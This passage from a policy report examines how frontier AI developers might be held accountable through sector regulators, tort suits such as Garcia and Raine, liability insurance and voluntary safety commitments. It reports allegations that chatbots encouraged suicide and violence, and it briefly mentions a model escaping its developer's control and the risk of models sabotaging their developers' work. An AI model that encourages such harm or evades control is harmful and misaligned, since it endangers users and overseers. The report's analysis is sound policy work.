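India made a similar choice in November 2025. Its AI governance guidelines concluded that the country didn't need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws on technology, data protection and consumer rights could deal with many of the risks. They recommended a group of officials to coordinate the regulators, with advice from an expert committee and an AI safety institute. Three months later the government used its existing technology law to require labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and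 video, which was much faster than passing a new statute.

Relying on existing agencies makes more sense for India than for the United States. Indian companies mostly build on foreign AI models, and India's regulators have far more control over a bank in Mumbai than over a developer in San Francisco. The five leading developers are American, so if American agencies don't check a model before its release, regulators in other countries may have little chance to check it themselves.

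### Who is responsible before anyone uses a model?

The main objection to the sector model is that no agency is responsible for a general-purpose model until someone puts it to a particular use. For example, Covington reports that under the approach in the FDA's discussion paper, the device manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, and the FDA would not evaluate the underlying model separately. But Hall Render (2026) points out that the manufacturer may know little about how the developer trained, tested or changed that model. The FDA suggests that developers could give the agency this information in confidence, but they would be free to refuse.

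The arrangement can also waste a lot of work. Suppose 200 medical products use the same model, and each manufacturer spends $100,000 checking its product whenever the developer updates the model. Every update then costs $20 million, much of it spent repeating the same tests. The developer could run the shared tests once and would know better where to look for problems. Groups representing health care providers made a similar point to the FDA in October, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). They said technology companies should be responsible for these devices because those companies are best equipped to evaluate them.

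Supporters reply that harm happens when people use AI, and that this is where sector regulators know the most. Nabil compares using AI to run a nuclear reactor with using it to spot scratches on surfaces in the plant. The same model could do both jobs, but only the first could cause a disaster, and testing the model alone can't show which job it will be given. This reply is convincing for loan decisions and medical diagnoses, because a specialist in lending, for example, will notice problems that a specialist in AI would miss.

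Relying on existing agencies also works for some very serious misuse. A person who designs a pathogen with an AI model still has to obtain the DNA, so the government could require every company that sells synthetic DNA to screen its orders. That would help even if the person had used a Chinese open-weight model. But Washington has relied largely on guidance and funding conditions for DNA screening, so the agencies would need stronger powers for this defense to work.

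The reply fails when the harm comes before any customer is involved. The Hugging Face breach, which came mainly from an unreleased OpenAI model, involved no patient, borrower or job applicant, so the health, lending and employment regulators had no role. No sector regulator is in charge of AI laboratories, even if testing a model inside the company counts as a use, as a supporter could reasonably argue. If Congress created a regulator for them, it would be a dedicated regulator.

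The FTC comes closest to filling the gap, because its authority covers most industries. Its October subpoenas each run to more than 50 pages and ask for marketing materials and internal documents, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The request for marketing materials suggests the agency may compare what the companies promised with what they did. It could also call poor security an unfair practice if it caused substantial injury that people couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by benefits.

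Either approach would apply only after something had gone wrong. The FTC had no duty to inspect the models beforehand and no agreed standard to inspect them against. It is also slow. In 2023 it began investigating whether ChatGPT broke consumer law, and Claims Journal (2025) described the investigation as ongoing in September 2025. If a model escaped its developer's control, a good investigation two years later would do little about that accident, though it would help prevent another.

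### The end of Chevron deference

Agencies that want to extend an old statute to cover AI have also had a harder time in court since June 2024, when the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under that doctrine, which dated from 1984, judges deferred to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Judges can still give weight to an agency's reading, but only to the extent that they find it persuasive.

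LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024), written before the ruling, explains the difference with a case about electric motors. Congress had let the Energy Department set standards for "small electric motors", and the department applied them to motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers said anything above one horsepower wasn't small. The department won because the court found its reading reasonable. Today it would have to convince the court that its reading was the best.

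The change matters more for AI than for motors, because the relevant laws are old and Congress couldn't have had AI in mind when it wrote them. The ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices dates from 1938. Plain fraud is still an easy case, so most of the FTC's past AI work is safe. Its proposed statement on accuracy is much more vulnerable to challenge, since a judge would have to agree that training a model in a certain way is itself deceptive. The ruling limits this administration's plans for AI as well as those of its critics.

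The FDA has already lost a case of this kind. In 2024 it issued a rule that treated tests developed by medical laboratories as devices. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, relying partly on *Loper Bright*, and held that such tests are professional services. Some lawyers now question the agency's authority over AI that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The FDA would have a better case there, because software that a company sells looks more like a device than a laboratory's service does. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the discussion paper doesn't say whether its ideas fit the agency's existing powers.

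An agency faces less legal risk when it relaxes its rules than when it tightens them. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985, courts have rarely reviewed an agency's decision not to enforce a law, and the FDA's pilot program relies on that kind of discretion. Existing agencies can therefore reduce their oversight of AI quite easily, but they may need help from Congress to expand it.

Congress could provide that help in a short law. LawAI suggests that a statute could expressly let an agency define a term such as "frontier model". Judges would then ask only whether the agency had stayed within the discretion Congress gave it. A one-page amendment could do the same for the FDA and medical chatbots. It would be easier to write than a full AI law, but Congress would still have to pass it.

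## Can lawsuits make developers careful?

People who believe an AI model has harmed them can sue its developer under tort law without waiting for Congress or an agency to act. Judges developed this law over centuries to compensate people for wrongful injuries. By December 2026, nine American states and dozens of private claimants had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. None of these cases appears to have reached a verdict, so there is still little evidence on whether liability makes frontier developers more careful.

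### What a claimant has to prove

Most claims against AI companies rest on negligence or product liability. In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would be, and that this caused them damage. The company's conduct matters less in a product liability case, where the claimant has to show that the company sold a product, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused the damage.

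Lawyers often call product liability "strict" because the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. But an AI model's alleged defect is usually in its design, and courts often judge a design by weighing its risks against the cost of a safer one, much as they would in a negligence case. In California, though, where many of the chatbot cases are, the company may have to prove that its design's benefits outweigh the risks once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury.

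Full strict liability goes further. A company that blasts rock with explosives pays for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution.

| | Negligence | Product liability | Strict liability for dangerous activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | The company took too little care | The product had a bad design or inadequate warnings | Nothing needs to be wrong |
| What caused the damage | The lack of care | The defect | The activity, through the danger that makes it unusual |
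| Hardest step in an AI case | Showing what reasonable care required | Showing that a model is a product and that its design was defective | Persuading a court that AI belongs with explosives |

Courts also compensate only some kinds of damage. Death and physical injury clearly qualify, but American courts usually reject negligence and product liability claims for purely financial losses. A business that lost sales because of an AI-assisted cyberattack might therefore recover nothing.

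A developer can't defend itself simply by showing that its rivals are equally careless. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about tugboats that had no working radio receivers. Most tugs didn't have them either, but the owner still lost because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo. They conclude that voluntary standards, such as the government's framework for managing AI risk, already carry some legal weight, since a court can use them to decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

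### When someone else misuses the model

Proof is harder when a third party causes the harm. After a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This is a serious defense because courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's crime.

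It is weaker if the company had a warning. Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven federal suits in April 2026. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but didn't report it (Michigan Public, 2026). According to Newsday, Sam Altman apologized that the company had not alerted the police when it banned the account.

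If courts hold developers liable only for threats they notice, developers may have a reason to stop looking. A better rule would also treat a failure to look as negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* points out that nuclear operators remain responsible for harm by third parties if their own security was inadequate, and proposes a similar responsibility for AI companies. The comparison works well for stolen model weights but less well for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because even a very accurate system for spotting threats would send the police a huge number of false alarms.

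Responsibility can also be split among several companies. If a hospital's chatbot gives fatal advice, the hospital can blame the firm that built the chatbot, and that firm can blame the developer of the underlying model. Under American law, the maker of a component is usually liable only if the component was itself defective or if the maker had a substantial role in designing the finished product. The developer of a general-purpose model can argue that neither applies. A claimant may have to sue all three and pay for expert evidence against each.

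The evidence is also hard to work with. A model can give different answers to the same question, and the developer may have withdrawn the version at issue before the trial. Saved conversations help a great deal because they show exactly what the model wrote, but they can't show what the user would have done without the model's answer.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he killed himself in 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged that he died shortly after a chatbot imitating Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* encouraged him, according to Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother’s lawsuit over son’s suicide* (2026). Her claims included negligence and product liability.

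In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, in a ruling that other judges don't have to follow. The headline of one article, *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025), slightly overstates her decision. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

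The ruling mattered for companies that help build a product. Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers represented Garcia, stresses that the claims against Google survived because she had sufficiently alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the dangers. The founders also had to remain in the case. Personal liability could be a useful deterrent, since founders may worry more about losing their own money than the company's.

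The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that they also agreed to settle cases in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the court documents didn't disclose the terms. A settlement spares a family years of litigation, but this one left no appeals ruling on whether a chatbot is a product, and other developers couldn't learn how much they might have to pay over a similar death.

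Character.AI had already changed its service. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25, limit those chats to two hours a day until then, and introduce age checks, according to Fortune (2025). This was a large concession for a company whose main product was open-ended chat. Regulators were also pressing the company, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason.

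### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. They allege that the company's systems detected how serious his situation was but let the conversations continue (Fortune, 2025). They also argue that OpenAI could have ended the conversations, because it already blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). This is a good way to argue that a safer design was feasible, since OpenAI had already built a similar safeguard.

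OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its November 2025 response, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It also argued that he had misused the chatbot and broken its terms of service. The first two points don't settle causation, since a person already at risk can still die because of something a chatbot wrote. The law doesn't require the chatbot to be the only cause, so a jury would have to decide whether it was a substantial one.

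In February 2026 a judge combined the case with 11 others, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed (San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). Combining cases avoids repeated work, but it can also delay a family whose case is further along. The order paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over. That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the claimants' lead lawyers in August, almost a year after the Raines sued (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

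The group had grown to 33 cases by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that product liability law doesn't cover ChatGPT because it is a service. The families answer that they object to design choices, such as making the chatbot seem emotionally intimate. Schulman doesn't appear to have decided the question. If OpenAI wins on this point, the families can still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that the company was careless.

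Similar facts can also raise separate questions of causation. After a man killed his mother and then himself, both estates sued OpenAI. In April 2026 a federal judge let the son's estate continue its case alongside the mother's, which is one of the coordinated cases in state court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the judge's reasoning that a model might encourage harm to others without encouraging self-harm, or the reverse.

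### Have the lawsuits changed anything?

On the day the Raine family sued OpenAI, the company published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, and it introduced parental controls the following month. The timing suggests that a lawsuit can affect a company's behavior long before a verdict, if only through bad publicity.

Compensation alone would probably not worry a company of OpenAI's size. If each of the 33 coordinated cases ended in an award of $10 million, OpenAI would pay $330 million. That is about 0.04% of the company's value, which is about $852 billion based on the stake it reportedly offered the government. Punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct, could make the total much larger.

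Claims by states could also make developers careful. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they weren't. A state making this claim usually doesn't have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death. Consumer laws also often set a penalty for each violation. If a court counted 100,000 misled users at $5,000 each, the penalties would total $500 million.

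State lawsuits also help with harms that are too small or too scattered for individuals to sue over. The October complaints mention suicides, bad tax advice and the collection of children's data, and they cite the Hugging Face breach. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, so at least one court has a case that comes close to the question of what a developer may do with a model before release.

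Courts can also act before harm occurs. In April 2026 a woman told a California judge that her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her. Within days, the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). She got the order because she could identify both the danger and the account. Nobody could get a similar order against an unknown criminal, or against a dangerous ability that only the developer knew about.

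### Gabriel Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that courts or legislatures treat the training and release of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would then be strictly liable for the resulting harm.

His main complaint about negligence is that courts would examine too few of a developer's decisions. A court can ask whether a developer skipped a known safety test, but it is much less likely to ask whether the developer should have spent two more years on safety research, or built the model at all. If nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe, a developer could take every recognized precaution, create a large risk and still not be negligent. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for any resulting harm anyway,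 so it would have a reason to look for better precautions.

Strict liability doesn't help with accidents too large for the company to pay for, so Weil also proposes that courts award punitive damages when a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. These damages would be for the risk the developer took, even if it wasn't malicious or reckless. The developer would in effect pay for the catastrophe in advance, while it still had money and the courts still functioned.

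In the earlier example, a developer with $100 billion in assets has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion accident. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $1 billion of it and can ignore the other $9 billion. Suppose there is also a 10% yearly chance of a warning accident, in which the same kind of failure does $100 million of damage. Punitive damages of $90 billion for each warning accident would add the missing $9 billion to the developer's expected costs. If the $2 billion precaution halved the chance of both accidents, it would then save the developer about $5 billion, so the developer would buy it.

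### Could courts apply it?

The $90 billion award in this example is 900 times the actual damage. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. A limit of nine times the compensation would allow only $900 million, and the precaution would then reduce the company's expected punitive damages by just $45 million a year. Weil can cite a 1993 case in which the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. A statute telling judges how to calculate the award might also help, but $90 billion would still be very hard to defend on appeal.

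Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If jurors put it at 0.1% a year, the same formula would give an award of $9 billion. At 5% the award would be $450 billion, far more than the company has. Experts disagree by at least that much, so the outcome might depend on which witness the jurors trusted. Hindsight might also sway jurors, since almost any accident looks predictable afterwards. Judges can reduce an excessive award, but they are no better than jurors at estimating the odds.

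The method also works only if warning accidents are fairly common. If their yearly chance were below 9%, the required award would exceed the $100 billion the company could pay. A company might also spend money preventing or hiding warning accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would concentrate the extra damages on accidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk. That is the right principle, though a court may struggle to identify those accidents.

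Strict liability may also discourage useful work. A developer that helps to cure a disease earns only a fraction of what the cure is worth to patients, but it would pay for all the harm its model caused, so it might hold back a model that would do more good than harm. Supporters can reply that society could reward the benefits separately, for example with prizes or research grants, and still hold the company liable for the harm.

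Some harms might go uncompensated under any version of the proposal. A Chinese developer with no assets in the United States could ignore an American judgment, and an anonymous group that modified an open-weight model might never be found. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to bring or hear a claim. Weil's advance payments are the only part of tort law that could discourage a developer from risking extinction, so they may be worth trying even if courts can apply them only roughly.

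### Can insurers act as regulators?

Weil would also make developers carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect a developer, charge more for risky behavior, or refuse cover until the developer improves its security.

But insurance can also make companies careless, because somebody else pays for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh moral hazard. He finds that some insurers have enforced safety codes, paid for research and even lobbied for stricter rules, while others have charged too little to win customers or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information.

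By his account, insurers can do the most to make a company careful when an accident would be catastrophic and the victims aren't its customers, because the fear of losing sales is then a weaker incentive. Their effect also depends on who buys the insurance, who sells it, how much sellers compete, and how quickly and unpredictably the risk changes.

Frontier AI meets only some of these conditions. The possible harm is great and the victims may be strangers, so insurers have plenty of room to improve developers' incentives. But the risk is new and changes with every model, and insurers have no past catastrophes on which to base a price. Expectations of a government bailout would further weaken the incentive to be careful.

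A developer wouldn't buy enough cover voluntarily. Suppose the company with $100 billion in assets could buy a $500 billion policy. At a 1% chance of the accident, a fair premium would be $5 billion a year. A $1 trillion accident would still bankrupt the company, so the policy would help only the victims. If the law made the company buy the policy and the insurer halved the premium for taking the $2 billion precaution, the company would take the precaution because it would save $2.5 billion on the premium alone.

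No insurer is likely to sell a policy that big. Trout thinks the market could provide $20 billion of cover. The fair premium for that would be $200 million, and the precaution would cut it by only $100 million, so the insurer would have to influence the developer mainly by refusing cover. When insurance is compulsory, refusing cover amounts to withholding a license, and it works only if the developer can't go to a less strict insurer.

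This helps to explain why Trout makes the unusual recommendation that a single specialized insurer cover a few major developers against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He would prefer a mutual, which its policyholders own. He would also bar a developer from using an insurer of which it is the sole owner, since the risk would then stay within the company. He thinks that requiring developers to buy a small amount of broad cover from any insurer would be much less useful, because insurers would focus on routine claims. Trout works in AI insurance and has a commercial interest in the idea, though he says his employer didn't fund the research.

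If the five leading developers owned a mutual insurer, they might agree to go easy on one another. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by putting independent experts on its board or by keeping a public regulator to check its work. One of the objections Trout lists to his plan is that insurance might displace other safety rules. That risk is a reason to treat insurers as additional inspectors rather than the only ones.

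### The nuclear model

The United States has used compulsory insurance for a catastrophic risk since 1957. Private insurers wouldn't fully cover nuclear reactors, and companies wouldn't build them without cover. The Price-Anderson Act required operators to buy the insurance that was available, added a government guarantee and capped their total liability.

Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operator of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, that raises the total to roughly $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, although Congress has promised to consider further help for victims. After a serious accident, operators give up many of their legal defenses, so victims don't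 have to prove carelessness.

The scheme has paid only modest claims so far. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million. A worse accident could easily exceed the cap. In 2016 the Japanese government put compensation for the Fukushima disaster at ¥7.9 trillion, or about $70 billion, more than four times what the American scheme could pay. *Catastrophic Liability* makes the general point that a cap on liability doesn't limit the harm. A cap weakens the company's reason to prevent the worst accidents and leaves victims or taxpayers to pay for the remaining damage.

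Pooling gives each reactor operator a reason to care how well the others are run, since it may have to pay for their accidents. If frontier AI developers had the same arrangement, Google would want to know whether OpenAI was skimping on safety, and it would have the expertise to judge.

Five developers could match the nuclear scheme's $16.3 billion by contributing about $3.3 billion each, but covering a $1 trillion accident would take $200 billion from each. A disaster at one company would probably also frighten investors away from all five, making the money hard to raise, whereas most electric utilities can keep selling power after an accident elsewhere. An AI pool would therefore need much of its cash in advance.

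### Statutes that widen or narrow liability

Legislators can make these cases easier or harder to win without creating a regulator. The EU has done the most to make them easier. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. The directive expressly covers software and AI systems, which settles, within the EU, most of the argument now before Judge Schulman. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.

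The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect and a causal link are likely can win unless the company disproves them. A company also remains fully liable to a victim when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. If a hacker exploits a defect in hospital software and a patient is harmed, the patient could therefore claim full compensation from the software's maker.

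The directive still has gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of personal data, so someone denied a loan by a biased system can't use it. A company can also usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and developers of frontier models may often use this defense. The directive doesn't count information as a product, so companies may argue that it doesn't cover bad advice from a chatbot.

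The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled some of these gaps by helping claimants prove negligence and covering a wider range of damage. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the product directive now depend on the national rules of the 27 member states.

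American lawmakers have proposed changes in both directions.

| Measure | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makes software a product and eases proof | Applies to products sold from December 9, 2026 |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Would have eased proof of negligence | Withdrawn |
| AI LEAD Act (Sens. Durbin and Hawley, 2025) | Would make AI systems products under federal law and let individuals and states sue | Not passed |
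| RISE Act (Sen. Lummis, 2025) | Would protect developers from some suits when professionals use their tools | Not passed |
| California's AB 316 | Stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously | In force since January 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act would give Americans roughly what the EU directive gives Europeans, and would prevent companies from using their terms of service to waive users' right to sue. Claimants would have to prove a defect, so the Act would do more for a family like the Raines than for the victims of a pandemic. The draft SAFE AI Act's liability rule, by contrast, focuses on harm that developers' models cause to outsiders.

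The RISE Act would create a safe harbor that protects developers from some lawsuits if they publish details of their models' design and limits. If a doctor or lawyer made a mistake while using such a model, the client could generally sue the professional but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless or dishonest. Publication would help careful professionals choose a tool, but they can't correct a hidden flaw in a model. The developer could, but it would have less financial reason to do so. Other proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they obtain private certification, which at least requires somebody to check their work.

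## Does self-regulation work?

American law requires little of frontier developers, so most of their efforts to prevent a catastrophe depend on their own promises. Some companies made these promises alone, and others made them jointly at a government's request.

### What companies promise

Companies make their most detailed promises in their safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It required the company to add stronger safeguards before going further if tests showed that a model had passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help make a biological weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic activated one such set of safeguards, ASL-3, which includes better protection against theft of the model's weights and filters that block dangerous requests. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since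 adopted similar frameworks.

In a joint pledge, several companies promise a government the same things. These pledges tend to be shorter and vaguer than a framework, because every signer has to accept the wording.

Technical standards are more precise but often cover procedures instead of results. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for example, an auditor can certify that a company has a system for managing AI risks, but the certificate doesn't mean that any particular model is safe.

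The main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum helps members share information about threats and publishes advice on testing, but it doesn't inspect or punish its members.

### Why would a company keep its word?

A company that breaks a promise may lose customers, especially banks and hospitals that worry about their own reputations. Investors could also object, since one disaster might destroy the value of their shares. They also seem willing to accept some caution. Anthropic's shares rose in November 2026 on news that it was holding back its next model, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

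Employees have more direct influence, because the best researchers could easily move to a rival. But they don't always use it to make a company more cautious. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Managers can also ignore employees. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach.

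The threat of a law is probably the strongest pressure on companies to regulate themselves, because legislators may see no need to act if companies behave well. But companies' promises may weaken once a law looks unlikely.

### The case for leaving it to companies

Supporters of self-regulation stress its speed. Thierer describes how federal officials issued non-binding guidance on driverless cars and had revised it to version 4.0 by January 2020. Such non-binding rules, known as soft law, also cross borders more easily than statutes do. Hemphill and Longstreet, in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk*, point out that any organization can create a soft-law program and that the program isn't confined to one jurisdiction. A developer could apply the same safety framework in every country where it sells a model.

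Self-regulation also does less harm if a feared risk turns out not to be real. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the full model nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse, whereas a legal ban might have lasted for years.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safeguard costs each of the five leading developers $200 million a year, and researchers discover after two years that it provides no protection. Under self-regulation, the companies could drop it at once. If a law required it and Congress took another six years to repeal that law, the companies would waste another $6 billion.

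But companies can drop a useful safeguard just as quickly. Hemphill and Longstreet accept that soft law lacks effective enforcement, and they cite research that favors combining industry rules with government oversight. When they wrote in 2023, they thought AI that outperformed people at everything was decades away, if it ever came. Winter and Bullock reply to Thierer that nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons without restriction, and that a truly transformative AI system could have comparable military importance. If they are right about the technology, the savings from avoiding unnecessary rules would be small compared with the possible damage.

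### How companies have kept their promises

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including promises to test their models, protect unreleased weights and report publicly on safety. Nine more companies joined over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

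The average company scored 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this, including Meta and Nvidia, so the other five averaged a little over 50%.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. A company has good reasons not to describe its defenses against theft, and some of the 16 companies mostly don't develop models. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company might have tested its models anyway. But Wang and colleagues identify a clear mistake in the design of the commitments, which is that nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies kept them.

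A precise promise is not enough if outsiders can't check it. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the research team had never received that much, and OpenAI had already disbanded the team. The public learned of the shortfall only because people who knew about it talked to a journalist.

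At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Four more signed later. Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by the end of 2025. One of them, xAI, produced a draft on time but missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months.

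Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the transparency commitments in its Seoul pledge. Google said it had kept them, and the pledge named nobody to settle such disagreements.

Independent graders have generally been unimpressed. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other developers grades of about D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so it may grade harshly. But the academic-run Foundation Model Transparency Index also reported low scores that month. Its average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, although the researchers had made the questions harder.

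### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic once described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

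Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. It had hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which didn't prove that they could help anyone make a weapon. Slower laboratory trials also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Meanwhile, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than safety. Some of the strongest planned safeguards also looked impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

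The political reason supports the worry that promises weaken when legislation becomes less likely. But under the new policy, Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards it already had. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it calls public but not binding, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It now describes several of its former commitments as recommendations for the whole industry.

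The company also raised a threshold that it might soon have crossed. The old policy required a written case that risks were under control once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) stated on February 10 that its latest model hadn't reached that point but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy moved the threshold to the point at which AI would double the pace of progress. Anthropic still publishes reports on the risk that its models will sabotage its work, so the loss is smaller than it sounds. But it's hard to trust a limit that the company can raise as it gets close.

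Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. The rewrite is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. In November 2026 a group that included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of using "safety branding" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" seems unfair, since Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length. But if Anthropic's safety reputation is worth as much as the signers believe, the company has a financial reason to protect it.

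Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favorable. A footnote in the old promise let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without similar safeguards. The promise also discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it wouldn't keep. Their main remaining concern is that Anthropic mostly sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

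Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic slowed down anyway. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November 30 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

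This is some of the best evidence that a company will make a real sacrifice for safety without a law requiring it. OpenAI similarly halted the rollout of a new model in September over safety concerns. But both companies decided when to stop and will decide when to resume, and neither delay binds a rival. Both delays also came while the industry was under heavy pressure over the Hugging Face breach, so they don't show what companies would do under less pressure.

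### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

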